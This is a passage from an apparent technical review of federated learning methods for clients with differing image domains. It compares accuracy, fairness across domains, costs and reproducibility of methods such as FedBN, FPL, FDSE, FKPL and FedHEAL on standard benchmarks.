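| Office-Caltech | Amazon | 54.9 | 54.1 | 63.0 |
| Office-Caltech | Caltech | 40.2 | 44.8 | 45.3 |
| Office-Caltech | DSLR | 78.7 | 66.9 | 83.1 |
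| Office-Caltech | Webcam | 86.4 | 85.1 | 90.5 |
| DomainNet subset | Clipart | 41.0 | 48.8 | 51.2 |
| DomainNet subset | Infograph | 23.8 | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| DomainNet subset | Painting | 36.2 | 36.5 | 41.5 |
| DomainNet subset | Quickdraw | 73.1 | 56.1 | 71.3 |
| DomainNet subset | Real | 48.5 | 46.3 | 54.8 |
| DomainNet subset | Sketch | 34.0 | 36.6 | 42.1 |

FedAvg beat local-only training for five of these ten clients and FedBN for nine. FedBN was also more accurate than FedAvg in every domain. Yet the standard deviation of accuracy across domains rose from 17.4 to 20.4 on Office-Caltech and from 11.1 to 15.0 on DomainNet, because the domains that gained most, DSLR and Quickdraw, were already above average.

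Comparing FedAvg with local-only training changes which clients seem badly served. Quickdraw had the highest accuracy of any DomainNet domain under FedAvg, but its client scored 17 points lower than with local-only training, and the DSLR client scored 12 points lower. FedBN recovered most or all of these losses, so its wider spread in accuracy is hard to call unfair.

A third experiment used brain scans from four institutions to tell people with autism from controls. FedBN was more accurate than FedAvg at three of them and about 2 percentage points less accurate at the fourth, a difference within the variation between runs.

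Li, Zhang and colleagues also prove that training loss falls faster with FedBN than with FedAvg. The proof assumes a very wide two-layer network and clients that take one step per round, and it does not address which clients benefit.

FedBN only helps networks whose normalisation layers store means and variances. The small network in *Joint Domain-Class Modeling for Federated Learning Under Feature Skew* uses group normalisation, which rescales each image using its own mean and variance, so the server has no stored statistics to average. Part of the domain bias that researchers measure may therefore depend on the type of normalisation they chose.

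### Features confined to one domain

Well-scaled features are not always useful. Wang, Shen and colleagues, whose method F2DC includes the weighting rule described earlier, calculated the singular values of the covariance matrix of PACS image features, which measure the variation along each independent direction. With FedAvg, many of these values were close to zero, so the features occupied only a narrow part of the available space. They call this dimensional collapse and attribute it to clients fitting patterns specific to their own domain.

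However, a narrow range of features does not prove domain bias. A classifier needs only six directions to separate the seven PACS classes, so a network trained on a single domain could also end up with many near-zero values. F2DC produced more evenly distributed values and higher accuracy, but that does not establish that the collapse caused the low accuracy.

FedHEAL and FDSE try to remove domain-specific information. Wang, Shen and colleagues argue that this also removes useful information, because a pen stroke in a sketch belongs to the style of the domain and also forms the outline of the object. F2DC therefore tries to correct domain-specific features:

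1. A small network, the decoupler, scores every unit in the last feature map and converts the scores into a mask of values close to 0 or 1.
2. Units with a mask value near 1 form the "domain-robust" features, and the others form the "domain-related" features.
3. Training pushes the robust features toward the correct label and the related features toward the most likely wrong label. It also penalises similarity between the two sets.
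4. A second small network, the corrector, adjusts the related features. Training pushes the result toward the correct label.
5. The classifier receives the sum of the robust and the corrected features.

On PACS, mean accuracy was 75.1% with the robust features alone, 57.9% with the related features, 73.5% with the corrected features and 76.5% with the sum of the robust and corrected features. The related features clearly contained information about the class, since they gave the correct label more than half the time even though training had pushed them toward wrong labels. But adding the corrected features to the robust ones raised accuracy by only 1.3 points.

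The two modules helped most in the domains where FedAvg was least accurate. Added to plain FedAvg, they raised accuracy by 13.9 points on Photo and 13.4 on Art, compared with 5.1 on Cartoon and 3.4 on Sketch. The standard deviation of accuracy across domains fell from 11.74 to 6.80.

Adding the same modules to FPL, FedHEAL and FDSE gave mean accuracies between 74.8% and 75.5%, about the same as adding them to FedAvg (75.3%). The gains did not add up, so the modules and these three methods probably correct much of the same problem. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra layers, and the ablation does not rule this out because it has no version with layers of the same size and ordinary training.

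In F2DC, clients never send the decoupler or the corrector to the server. The test of separate feature sets requires a working decoupler, so the evaluated models apparently included these local parts. If so, F2DC is a partly local method, although most of the methods it is compared with give every client the same model.

### Class prototypes that lean toward common domains

Another approach gives all clients a common target for their features. A class prototype is the average feature vector of the images with one label, such as all the images of the numeral 7. In the basic scheme, each client sends its prototypes to the server, which averages them across clients. Clients then train their networks to produce features close to the averaged prototype for each image's label.

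In *Rethinking Federated Learning with Domain Shift*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2023) argue that the average prototype has the same flaw as the averaged model. It is biased toward the domain with the most clients, and one vector per class cannot represent several visual styles. Suppose eight clients from one domain have a prototype at 0, and two from another have theirs at 1. The average is 0.2, so the second domain's features have to move four times as far as the first's.

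Their method, FPL, first groups similar prototypes of the same class. In the example this gives two group averages, at 0 and 1, which they call cluster prototypes. The average of these, 0.5, is the "unbiased" prototype and gives each group equal influence. Local training uses both. One term pulls each image's features z toward the unbiased prototype. The other is a contrastive loss,

−log( Σ_{c in P} exp(cos(z, c)/τ) / Σ_{all c} exp(cos(z, c)/τ) ),

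where P contains the cluster prototypes of the correct class, the lower sum covers the cluster prototypes of every class, and τ is 0.02. It moves z closer to prototypes of its own class and away from the others.

The grouping step does not fully remove the bias. It links every prototype to its most similar neighbour and treats linked prototypes as one group, so no group can have fewer than two members. In the Office-Caltech experiment, Webcam had only one client, so its prototypes were always grouped with those of at least one other domain. In the Digits experiment, the seven USPS clients could form up to three groups, and each would count as much as another domain's only group.

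Removing the bias gave a small gain. The table shows mean accuracy (%) across domains for training with only the term that pulls features toward one target.

| Target for the features | Digits | Office-Caltech |
|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 80.14 | 54.36 |
| Plain average of prototypes | 81.16 | 58.47 |
| Unbiased prototype | 81.98 | 59.21 |

On Office-Caltech, the plain average provided about 85% of the improvement. Compared with the plain average, the unbiased prototype raised accuracy by 4.3 points on DSLR and lowered it by 1.8 on Webcam. That fits the weakness in the grouping step, though both differences could be noise on such small domains. The full method did better, with 61.63% on Office-Caltech and 83.12% on Digits, and most of its gains were on weak domains. SYN rose from 55.01% to 61.20%, DSLR from 36.00% to 48.00% and Webcam from 45.86% to 55.86%.

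Some later work objects to using common targets across domains. *An Enhanced Federated Prototype Learning Method under Domain Shift* (2024) argues that a client's features may differ from another domain's prototype because the domains express the class differently, not because the client's parameters need to change. Pulling features toward every prototype of the class would then make the model generalise worse.

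The objection applies more to FPL's unbiased prototype than to its contrastive loss. That loss pulls an image's feature vector z toward each prototype c of its class in proportion to exp(cos(z, c)/τ). With τ = 0.02, a prototype with a cosine similarity 0.1 higher pulls about 150 times as hard, so z moves almost entirely toward the nearest one. *FedDAP* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by keeping separate prototypes for each domain.

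### Shared extractors and local erasers

*Federated Learning with Domain Shift Eraser* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FDSE, which divides every layer except the final classifier into a shared extractor and a local eraser. The extractor is an ordinary layer with half as many output channels. The eraser derives the remaining channels from the extractor's output with small filters that need little computation. In one layer the paper describes, the eraser has 94 times fewer parameters than the extractor.

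During local training, a penalty pulls the mean and variance of each eraser's output toward the shared model's statistics. This is almost the reverse of FedBN, which lets the dark and bright domains in the example keep their own means. FDSE trains the erasers to give both domains the same mean, so that common statistics fit both.

The server combines the extractors layer by layer, choosing weights so that the combined update does not conflict with any client's update. It gives each client its own weighted average of the erasers, with more weight on clients whose erasers are similar to its own. Clients from similar domains can therefore learn from each other without domain labels.

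Wang, Wang and colleagues compared FDSE with other methods, using AlexNet and one client per domain. The table gives mean accuracy over clients (%), averaged over five runs.

| Method | What stays local | DomainNet subset | Office-Caltech | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only training | Everything | 52.96 | 62.72 | 57.16 |
| FedAvg | Nothing | 67.53 | 86.26 | 72.10 |
| FedHEAL | Nothing | 67.96 | 86.29 | 73.51 |
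| FedBN | Normalisation layers | 72.25 | 87.01 | 79.47 |
| Ditto | A second, personal model | 72.82 | 88.72 | 80.03 |
| FDSE | Erasers | 74.50 | 91.58 | 82.17 |

The partly local methods beat the shared models by a clear margin on DomainNet and PACS. On Office-Caltech, FedBN's lead over FedAvg was smaller than the variation between runs, and FedProx and FedDyn, which like FedAvg share the whole model, did slightly better than FedBN.

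FedBN achieved about two thirds of FDSE's improvement over FedAvg on DomainNet and almost three quarters on PACS. FDSE's divided layers, without the penalty or the averaging rules, reached 72.19%, 86.13% and 80.72% on the three benchmarks, close to FedBN's results. So much of the benefit seems to come from letting each client rescale its own values.

FDSE's smaller layers also cut communication to about 25 MB per round, from 50 MB for FedBN, and local training time is similar.

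### Separate encoders and a new classifier

With FKPL, Wu and colleagues avoid averaging across domains until the last step but still produce one model for all clients:

1. Each client shrinks its images to 32 × 32 pixels and sends the server up to ten vectors that summarise how the images of each class vary.
2. The server measures the angle between the clients' sets of vectors and groups clients whose angles are small. This happens once, before training.
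3. Each group trains its own ResNet-10 with FedAvg for 100 rounds.
4. The server removes the classifiers and joins the four remaining networks, the encoders, side by side. Every image now has 4 × 512 = 2,048 features. The encoders are frozen, so their parameters no longer change.
5. Clients calculate the joined features of their training images and class prototypes for each group. They mix each image's features with the prototype of the same class from every group, and upload the mixtures with their labels.
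6. The server trains one linear classifier on all the uploads.

Joining the encoders preserves the features from each one. A classifier on the 2,048 features can reproduce any group's original classifier by using only that group's block of features, or it can combine all four blocks.

Two ablations show how much the encoders and the classifier each contribute. In one, Wu and colleagues kept the joined encoders but trained the classifier on the clients with FedAvg. In the other, they kept the server-trained classifier but replaced the joined encoders with FedAvg's single encoder. The table compares both with plain FedAvg and the full method (accuracy in per cent).

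| Encoder | Classifier | DSLR | Office-Caltech mean | Art | Sketch | PACS mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared (FedAvg) | Averaged | 44.67 | 69.15 | 49.85 | 50.55 | 58.54 |
| Shared (FedAvg) | Server-trained | 56.67 | 70.88 | 44.74 | 64.46 | 62.91 |
| Joined | Averaged | 36.67 | 63.02 | 40.20 | 45.22 | 52.06 |
| Joined | Server-trained | 76.67 | 73.01 | 45.83 | 79.62 | 67.00 |

With the joined encoders fixed, the new classifier raised accuracy from 36.67% to 76.67% on DSLR and from 45.22% to 79.62% on PACS's Sketch domain. Accuracy on the other three Office-Caltech domains changed by about half a point or less. So the averaged classifier left useful features unused on both DSLR and Sketch. Low weight in the average might explain this for DSLR, which had one of the ten clients, but not for Sketch, which had six of the 20, more than any other domain.

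A more general explanation is that each client fits the classifier to one domain. In the joined space, a client can rely mostly on features that separate the classes well in its own images, and the average of these classifiers may not work for any domain. By contrast, the server-trained classifier has to fit examples from every domain at once.

Domain bias appears to affect the encoder as well as the classifier. Replacing the classifier on top of FedAvg's encoder raised accuracy by 12 points on DSLR and 14 on Sketch, and replacing the encoder as well added another 20 and 15 points. Neither change helped Art, which remained below its FedAvg accuracy. Its problem must have another cause, perhaps too few training images for so varied a style.

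The value of grouping clients by domain is also uncertain. When Wu and colleagues assigned clients to groups at random, mean accuracy on Office-Caltech was 74.92%, higher than FKPL's 73.01%, and accuracy on the DSLR domain reached 80.00%. Random grouping was 5.74 points worse than FKPL on PACS, where the domains differ more, and about a point worse on DomainNet. On Office-Caltech, having several encoders and a server-trained classifier seems to matter more than which clients trained each encoder.

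### What the joined model costs

Every prediction has to run all four encoders. On a fast graphics card, classifying one PACS image took 3.1 milliseconds, compared with 0.8 for a single encoder. On Office-Caltech it took 8.2 milliseconds, about ten times as long as one encoder, and about 19 times as long in batches of 32 images. Running four encoders should not make that large a difference, so measurement overhead may explain part of the Office-Caltech timings. The extra time would matter more on a phone.

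For each image, a client uploads four mixtures of 2,048 numbers, which comes to about 5 MB in total for the average PACS client. This is less than the 19 MB or so per client that Wang, Shen and colleagues measured in every round of training a ResNet-10, but the client must also download all four encoders.

The larger concern is privacy, because FKPL sends the server information about every training image. Wu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could reconstruct images from it. On Office-Caltech, reconstructions from mixed features were worse than those from unmixed ones, with a PSNR (a measure of image similarity) of 6.92 decibels against 8.43. But 8.43 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 38% of the full brightness range, so the attack barely worked even on unmixed features. The test therefore cannot show how well mixing would protect against a stronger attack.

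If only two clients in a group have images of a class, each can also recover the other's prototype exactly by subtracting its own from the group's average. The server needs the individual features, not just their sum, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. FPL's grouping of prototypes and FDSE's personal averages of erasers have the same requirement. FedBN does not, because its server only averages the layers other than batch normalisation.

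### What a new client receives

A client that joins after training can use the complete model immediately with FedAvg or FKPL, whereas with FedBN it receives a network without normalisation layers. Other clients from the same domain may have suitable layers, but FedBN does not share them.

The new client can estimate the missing statistics from its own images, without labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this by training on all domains but one and evaluating on the one left out. FedBN's client made one pass over its test images to collect the mean and variance of each channel. FDSE's client adjusted its erasers until their outputs matched the shared statistics. The table gives the mean accuracy over the domains left out.

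| Method | Office-Caltech | DomainNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 66.95 | 52.66 |
| FedBN, adapted | 66.60 | 54.94 |
| FDSE, not adapted | 66.91 | 53.24 |
| FDSE, adapted | 75.52 | 56.91 |

FedBN's advantage over FedAvg on known domains mostly disappeared on new ones. FDSE did better, but its Office-Caltech result depends on very few images. The reported accuracies are consistent with test sets of 15 images for DSLR and 29 for Webcam, so FDSE's lead over FedAvg would be two images on DSLR and three on Webcam. Its 4-point lead on DomainNet is more convincing.

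All the new clients did much worse than clients that had taken part in training. When their domains were included in training, FDSE averaged 91.58% on Office-Caltech and 74.50% on DomainNet, 16 and 18 points higher than for new clients. Adaptation also requires a collection of images before the first reliable prediction, which is easy for a hospital with an archive of scans but harder for a phone that has just been switched on.

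### Whether fairness still means the same thing

The usual definition of fairness compares single models that each serve every client, but partly local methods give each client a partly different model. Researchers can still calculate the standard deviation of accuracy across clients, but it now reflects both how well the shared layers serve each client and how well each client trained its own layers. A client with few images may do badly because its local layers are poor, even if the shared layers suit it.

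Comparing FedBN's spread directly with FedAvg's can therefore mislead, as the rise on Office-Caltech and DomainNet shows. A client's gain over local-only training is more informative here because it isolates the benefit of federation. It would also reveal a client whose model was almost entirely local and gained nothing from the others.

The usual tests also favour local layers because they test each client's model only on images from that client's own domain, so specialising carries no penalty. A hospital that replaces its scanner, or receives a patient with scans from elsewhere, needs a model that works outside its usual domain. A shared model with fairly even accuracy across domains offers some protection in such cases, while local layers fitted to the old scanner may not.

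However, a single classifier can be a compromise even when the features are good. Wu and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each group on the frozen FKPL features, and each was more accurate in its group's domain than the shared one. If each client always sees the same kind of image and the only goal is accuracy on that client's data, there is a strong case for partly local models. If clients' data change, or many clients join without labels, one shared model is safer.

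### How clients learn their domain

Some of these methods require grouping the clients that belong together. Wu and colleagues group clients using a different threshold on each benchmark, from 4.2 to 11.5 degrees. Anyone running a federation with unknown domains would have to choose this threshold without a known correct grouping to check it against.

In the paper on joint domain-class modeling, the server infers "pseudo-domains" from a short training run in which all clients start with the same model and train for a few passes over their data. It groups clients by the direction of their updates in the last layers, and picks the number of groups at the point where adding more no longer improves the fit much.

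How well this works depends on the number of training passes and the batch size. With 40 PACS clients, agreement with the true domains (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was between 0.61 and 0.70 after one pass, and between 0.96 and 0.99 after five passes with small or medium batches. With the largest batches it stayed between 0.70 and 0.84. Finding the correct number of groups was harder. After three passes with medium batches, the procedure found four groups in all five runs with ten clients, but in only one of five runs with 40 clients, each of which had less data.

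JDFL then enlarges the classifier of a single shared model. With four pseudo-domains and seven classes, the classifier has 28 outputs, one for each combination, and a prediction counts as correct if the highest output belongs to the right class in any pseudo-domain. A client therefore does not need to know its domain to use the model. One version of the training assigns most of an image's label to the output for its class in its client's own pseudo-domain and divides the rest among the outputs for the same class in similar pseudo-domains. The other version assigns each image's label to a randomly chosen pseudo-domain.

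With FedAvg, the random version did at least as well as the version that uses the groups. On PACS, with all ten clients taking part in every round, it reached 71.80%, compared with 70.30% for the version that uses the groups and 69.40% for plain FedAvg. The corresponding figures on Office-Caltech were 76.97%, 76.51% and 73.10%. Accuracy also changed little between two and seven pseudo-domains. Knowing the domains seems to have mattered little for these gains, which may come mostly from the more flexible classifier and the randomness in training. Enlarging the classifier without either labelling scheme did not help.

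JDFL also requires every client to take part in the first grouping step, which is realistic for a few hospitals but not for millions of phones. FKPL has the same requirement in practice, since a client missing at the start would have no group to train with. FDSE avoids fixed groups by comparing erasers in each round, and FedBN needs no groups.

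## How well the remedies hold up when tested again

Researchers who propose a remedy usually test it first themselves, on simulated clients, so tests by other groups are better evidence. At least three later papers use FedHEAL as a baseline, and their results disagree. It raised mean accuracy in all of one group's experiments, lowered it in all of another's and barely changed it in a third group's main comparison. FDSE, the method with local erasers, also did well in one comparison and badly in another.

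### FedHEAL's original experiments

Chen and colleagues simulated 20 clients, five for each of the four domains. Each client received 1% of its domain's images on Digits and 10% on Office-Caltech. The clients trained a ResNet-10 for 200 rounds, making ten passes over their data per round at a learning rate of 0.001. The table compares FedHEAL with FedAvg and four other fairness methods. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across domains, in percentage points.

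| Method | Digits mean | Digits spread | Digits worst domain (SYN) | Office-Caltech mean | Office-Caltech spread | Office-Caltech worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 76.00 | 23.82 | 41.35 | 58.35 | 11.13 | 45.52 |
| AFL | 76.49 | 23.12 | 44.42 | 58.83 | 7.84 | 48.28 |
| q-FFL | 76.59 | 22.79 | 44.48 | 57.28 | 5.73 | 51.72 |
| Ditto | 76.16 | 23.62 | 41.89 | 61.92 | 6.20 | 56.25 |
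| FedFV | 76.97 | 23.17 | 44.14 | 62.41 | 6.72 | 55.36 |
| FedHEAL | 78.09 | 22.08 | 46.45 | 64.85 | 3.80 | 59.28 |

FedHEAL was best on every measure. (The comparison with Ditto is not quite fair, because Chen and colleagues averaged Ditto's personal models into one shared model, which is not how Ditto is meant to serve clients.)

The improvement on Office-Caltech came mostly from Webcam, where accuracy rose from 45.52% to 66.21%. DSLR gained 9 percentage points, Caltech gained less than one and Amazon lost almost 5. The reported accuracies are consistent with test sets of 58 images for Webcam and 30 for DSLR. If the test sets were that size, the model correctly classified 12 more Webcam images and about 3 more DSLR images. Each Webcam client trained on at most 30 images, and each DSLR client on at most 16.

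Chen and colleagues also added FedHEAL to six training methods other than FedAvg. In all 14 combinations of training method and benchmark, the mean rose and the spread fell. The mean gained 0.9 to 4.0 points on Digits and 0.3 to 15.1 on Office-Caltech. This consistency is encouraging, but the 14 results are not independent, because they fixed the random seed. If that seed happened to give the clients data that suit FedHEAL, it would improve all 14 results.

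### What the Digits ablation says about the causes

Chen and colleagues designed the filter to reduce update conflict and the distance-based weights to correct biased aggregation. They tested each part separately on Digits.

| Version | MNIST | USPS | SVHN | SYN | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 89.84 | 93.25 | 79.54 | 41.35 | 76.00 | 23.82 |
| Filter only | 92.19 | 95.32 | 76.32 | 44.37 | 77.05 | 23.32 |
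| Weights only | 90.05 | 95.16 | 78.76 | 44.83 | 77.20 | 22.64 |
| Both | 90.27 | 95.69 | 79.94 | 46.45 | 78.09 | 22.08 |

Each part of FedHEAL improved accuracy on SYN, and together they raised it by 5 points. But the full method still misclassified more than half of the SYN images, and the accuracy gap between the best and worst domains narrowed only from 51.90 to 49.24 points. Because the gap shrank so little, either conflicting updates and biased weights are minor causes of it on Digits, or FedHEAL only partly corrects them. The filter may be only a partial correction, since at the chosen thresholds it keeps most of the changes it is supposed to discard.

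The weights narrowed the spread more than the filter did (by 1.18 points, compared with 0.50) and lowered accuracy on the other domains less. The filter alone lowered accuracy on SVHN by 3 points.

The choice of settings may have slightly inflated FedHEAL's results. Chen and colleagues tried several values of β, which controls how fast the weights respond, and adopted 0.4 because it gave the highest mean, 77.20%. The same figure appears in the ablation, so they seem to have tuned the method on the results they report rather than on separate validation data. This hardly matters for β, which had little effect, but it may matter more for the filter's threshold, since Chen and colleagues admit that FedHEAL is sensitive to its settings.

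### Later tests by other groups

Wang, Shen and colleagues ran FedHEAL and FDSE as baselines for their method, F2DC, and Wu and colleagues did the same for FKPL. The table gives the mean accuracy over domains, with the spread in parentheses. All three groups divide by n − 1 when they calculate the spread.

| Benchmark | Study | FedAvg | FedHEAL | FDSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Caltech | Chen and colleagues | 58.35 (11.13) | 64.85 (3.80) | – |
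| Office-Caltech | Wang, Shen and colleagues | 55.86 (8.27) | 61.71 (4.95) | 63.18 (4.50) |
| Office-Caltech | Wu and colleagues | 69.15 (17.39) | 61.94 (7.04) | 55.79 (20.43) |
| Digits | Chen and colleagues | 76.00 (23.82) | 78.09 (22.08) | – |
| Digits | Wang, Shen and colleagues | 81.24 (20.42) | 82.43 (17.45) | 84.15 (16.19) |
| PACS | Wang, Shen and colleagues | 66.39 (11.74) | 73.34 (6.54) | 73.13 (6.83) |
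| PACS | Wu and colleagues | 58.54 (9.85) | 52.99 (9.49) | 71.06 (14.96) |
| DomainNet subset | Wu and colleagues | 63.16 (10.21) | 58.99 (12.13) | 53.58 (12.41) |

In tests by Wang, Shen and colleagues, FedHEAL raised the mean on all three benchmarks, by 1 to 7 points, and had the second-highest mean of ten methods on PACS. Wu and colleagues found that it lowered the mean on all three of their benchmarks, by 4 to 7 points, and ranked tenth or eleventh out of 13 methods.

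FedHEAL's original result partly held up. On Digits and Office-Caltech, the benchmarks on which Chen and colleagues developed it, the domain that FedAvg served worst gained accuracy in every test, and the spread in accuracy across domains always fell. This includes Wu and colleagues' Office-Caltech test, where DSLR gained 7 points but the other three domains lost accuracy. On PACS, the worst-served domain, Art, gained 13 points in one study and lost 6 in the other. On DomainNet, the worst-served domain lost almost 6 points.

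FDSE's results are less consistent. It beat FedAvg on every benchmark in the first study. In the second, it was the best of the 13 methods on PACS but next to last on Office-Caltech and last on DomainNet. On Office-Caltech's Webcam domain it scored 34.14%, compared with 83.10% for FedAvg.

Wang, Wang and colleagues, who proposed FDSE, were the third group to test FedHEAL. They tuned the learning rate for every method and the threshold for FedHEAL. FedHEAL's gain in mean accuracy over FedAvg was at most 1.41 points, similar to or smaller than the variation between runs. They do not report the spread across domains. This is the best-tuned of the later tests, but it differs most from the original set-up because it has one client per domain.

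All three groups were promoting their own methods, so they had little reason to tune rival methods carefully. But Wu and colleagues do report baselines that beat their method, FKPL. FedBR, a 2023 method that reduces bias in local training, reached 80.39% on Office-Caltech, over 7 points more than FKPL, with a smaller spread.

A neutral benchmark would be more convincing. The survey and benchmark by Huang and colleagues covers generalisation, robustness and fairness, but it appeared before FedHEAL and shares two authors with the FedHEAL paper.

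### What could explain the reversal

The table sets out the main differences between the experiments.

| | Chen and colleagues | Wang, Shen and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Wang, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Caltech clients (Caltech, Amazon, Webcam, DSLR) | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Share of its domain's images per client | 10% | 20% | 25, 25, 50 and 100% | 80% |
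| PACS clients (Photo, Art, Cartoon, Sketch) | – | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 5, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Network | ResNet-10 | ResNet-10 | ResNet-10 | AlexNet |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Best of five values |
| Rounds | 200 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Passes per round | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 or 5 |
| Batch size | 64 or 16 | 64 | 64 | 50 |
| Random seeds | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| FedHEAL's threshold | Tuned per benchmark | Not given | Not given | Best of five values |

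The two studies that disagree most used the same type of network, learning rate, number of rounds, passes per round and batch size, so these settings cannot explain why FedHEAL helped in one and did harm in the other. Random variation is also an unlikely explanation, because FedHEAL's effect on PACS differed by 12.5 points between the two studies, whereas accuracy on PACS typically varied by 1 or 2 points between runs in the tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues. Wu and colleagues used a higher learning rate, which might explain why their results differ from the original ones.

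The amount of data is a better candidate explanation. On PACS, Wang, Shen and colleagues gave each client 30% of its domain's images, about 600 to 800 on average. Wu and colleagues report an average of 156 images per client and a maximum of 214, but the sampling ratios in their appendix imply an average of about 320 and at least 267 for every client. By either count, their clients had far less data, so their updates were probably noisier. That could hurt FedHEAL more than FedAvg, because FedHEAL relies on the direction and length of each client's update. However, FedHEAL did well in the original Office-Caltech experiments, where clients had even fewer images.

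The number of clients probably matters less. In *Joint Domain-Class Modeling for Federated Learning Under Feature Skew*, FedAvg's accuracy on PACS was 69.40% with 10 clients and 68.53% with 40 clients, half of which took part in each round. But this is not direct evidence about FedHEAL, which can concentrate the weight on a few clients.

Image size may also matter. Wu and colleagues shrank all images to 32 × 32 pixels. Wang, Shen and colleagues report a final feature map of 16 × 16 positions on PACS. A ResNet-10 for small images usually reduces width and height eightfold, so their images were probably 128 × 128, with 16 times as many pixels. The smaller images could explain why FedAvg scored 8 points lower on PACS in Wu and colleagues' test, but it is less clear why they would turn FedHEAL's gain into a loss.

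FedHEAL's weights do not appear to have favoured the wrong clients in Wu and colleagues' DomainNet experiment. The weights tend to favour clients that take many steps, so they could have tilted the model toward Painting. One client held all 1,600 Painting images and took about 250 steps per round, compared with 60 or 70 for each Sketch client. But accuracy on Painting fell by 5.9 points, more than in any other domain.

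All four DomainNet domains lost accuracy. A method that only shifts weight between domains would normally help at least one of them, so a loss in all four looks more like the result of a poorly chosen threshold or an error in the reimplementation. Wu and colleagues say they chose settings on validation data, but they list only the settings shared by all methods and those specific to FKPL. The two papers do not give enough information to tell these explanations apart. Doing so would require running both client allocations with the same code, at both image sizes and with several thresholds.

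FDSE gives each client its own eraser layers, so a test of one shared model on all domains has to use some version of them, and neither group says which version it used. If Wu and colleagues averaged the erasers or took those of a single client, Webcam images may have passed through layers fitted to another domain. That would fit the 34% accuracy, but it is a guess. Both groups also had to rebuild FDSE for a ResNet-10, whereas its main experiments used AlexNet and images 224 pixels wide.

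Changing the set-up does not always cause reversals like these. FPL, which is based on class prototypes, beat FedAvg on PACS by 4.2 points in the tests of Wang, Shen and colleagues, by 3.3 points in those of Wu and colleagues and by 4.0 points in those of Le and colleagues, who used a ResNet-18. These gains were similar even though FedAvg's own accuracy ranged from 58.54% to 77.07% across the three studies. Because the baseline varies this much, absolute accuracies from different papers are not comparable. On Digits, however, FPL gained 3 points in its original paper and none in the test by Wang, Shen and colleagues.

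### Noise, software and single runs

Small gains from a single run are hard to trust, even when the set-up stays the same. *BlazeFL* (2026), which introduces a federated learning simulator, reports ten runs of one experiment in Flower, a widely used simulation framework. When the random seeds were not controlled, the final accuracies had a standard deviation of 1.24 points. Setting a seed did not make the runs fully identical.

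Gwardys and colleagues, who tested whether removing conflict between updates helps, found one reason for this. The Flower framework passes on the clients' models in the order they finish, and because computers round their results, adding the models in a different order can change the sum. Software package versions also changed between runs until the researchers held them constant. They warn that effects below one point are smaller than several such artefacts, and they used 15 seeds for their CIFAR-10 comparisons.

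By this standard, the Digits evidence for FedHEAL is weak. If accuracy varied by 1.24 points between runs, the difference between two runs would vary by about 1.75. The full method gained 2.09 points, and the filter and the weights gained little more than one point each. This comparison is rough because the noise depends on the task. The later test on Digits found an average gain of 1.19 points over three seeds, which suggests that the effect is real but small.

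A method may also look best in a single run by chance. *Auto-FL-Research* (2026) describes an automated search for better training algorithms on six federated tasks. When the researchers re-ran the winning algorithms with five seeds each, all but one still beat the baseline. The exception was on CelebA face images, where the difference from the baseline was −0.0013 ± 0.0083.

Dadras and Yurtsever (2026) point out in *Paper-Faithful Federated Learning* that small errors in how an experiment divides the data or averages the models can change a comparison without causing the program to fail. Among other things, their software, FedBrew, checks that the aggregation weights match the stated rule and that no example belongs to two clients. Such checks would help most with baselines, because researchers have less reason to look for errors when a competitor's method performs badly than when their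 own does.

How an experiment divides the data can change the result as much as the method does. In *Perplexity Predicts Protection*, Naseer, Azhar and colleagues (2026) divided text datasets among ten clients with different label proportions. In one experiment, the score of the worst-served client varied by more than 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, depending only on the random division. In an earlier version of the study, they used a single division and concluded that a pretrained network widened the gap between the worst-served client and the others. With five divisions, a fairer score and equal amounts of local training, they found the opposite. They did not test which of these changes mattered most.

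Neither of the 2026 image studies varied how clients were allocated to domains within a benchmark, so their averages over three or five seeds do not show how much the results depend on that allocation.

### Larger and pretrained networks

Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested larger networks, apparently without pretraining. With a ResNet-50 on DomainNet, FedHEAL reached a mean accuracy of 64.52%, compared with 58.71% for FedAvg. That gain of almost 6 points is well beyond the variation between runs and much larger than the 0.43-point gain with AlexNet. FDSE reached 70.44%. On PACS, they used a vision transformer, which usually needs a lot of training data. FedAvg reached only 25.94% and FedHEAL 29.51%, and results varied by 3 to 4 points between runs. No method exceeded 40%, so this experiment provides little evidence about fairness.

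Pretraining makes a much larger difference than any of the remedies. CLIP, the network pretrained on images and captions, can classify an image without further training by picking the label whose description matches it best. *FedIA* (2026) reports that CLIP used in this way averages 96.02% on PACS, with 87.77% in its weakest domain. The spread across domains is 5.6 points. In the PACS test where FedHEAL did well, its mean was 73.34% and its spread 6.54. A client could therefore download CLIP, skip the federation and do better in every domain than with the shared ResNet-10. (CLIP learned from images collected across the web, which may include some of the benchmark's own.)

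Accuracy still varies between domains on harder benchmarks. On Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in four styles, CLIP reaches 89.55% accuracy in the best domain and 66.14% in the worst, again without further training.

Federated training can improve CLIP or make it worse. *Decoupled Training with Local Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that CLIP without further training scores 92.88% on Office-Caltech and 87.68% on DomainNet. PromptFL, in which clients jointly tune only the text prompts that describe the labels, reached 98.24% and 88.88% on the two datasets with a few training images per class and one domain per client. When the clients also had very different label proportions, two personalised methods, pFedDC and pFedMMA, fell to 72.01% and 82.25% on Office-Caltech, well below CLIP's 92.88%. These are averages over domains, so they do not show which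 clients lost most.

*FedDEAP* (2025) likewise reports that federated training from a pretrained network beats training from scratch on PACS, DomainNet and an Office dataset. Its method, which also tunes prompts, beat the strongest baseline by 2.03 points on average on PACS but by 6.73 points on Sketch, so sketches still seem to leave the most room for improvement.

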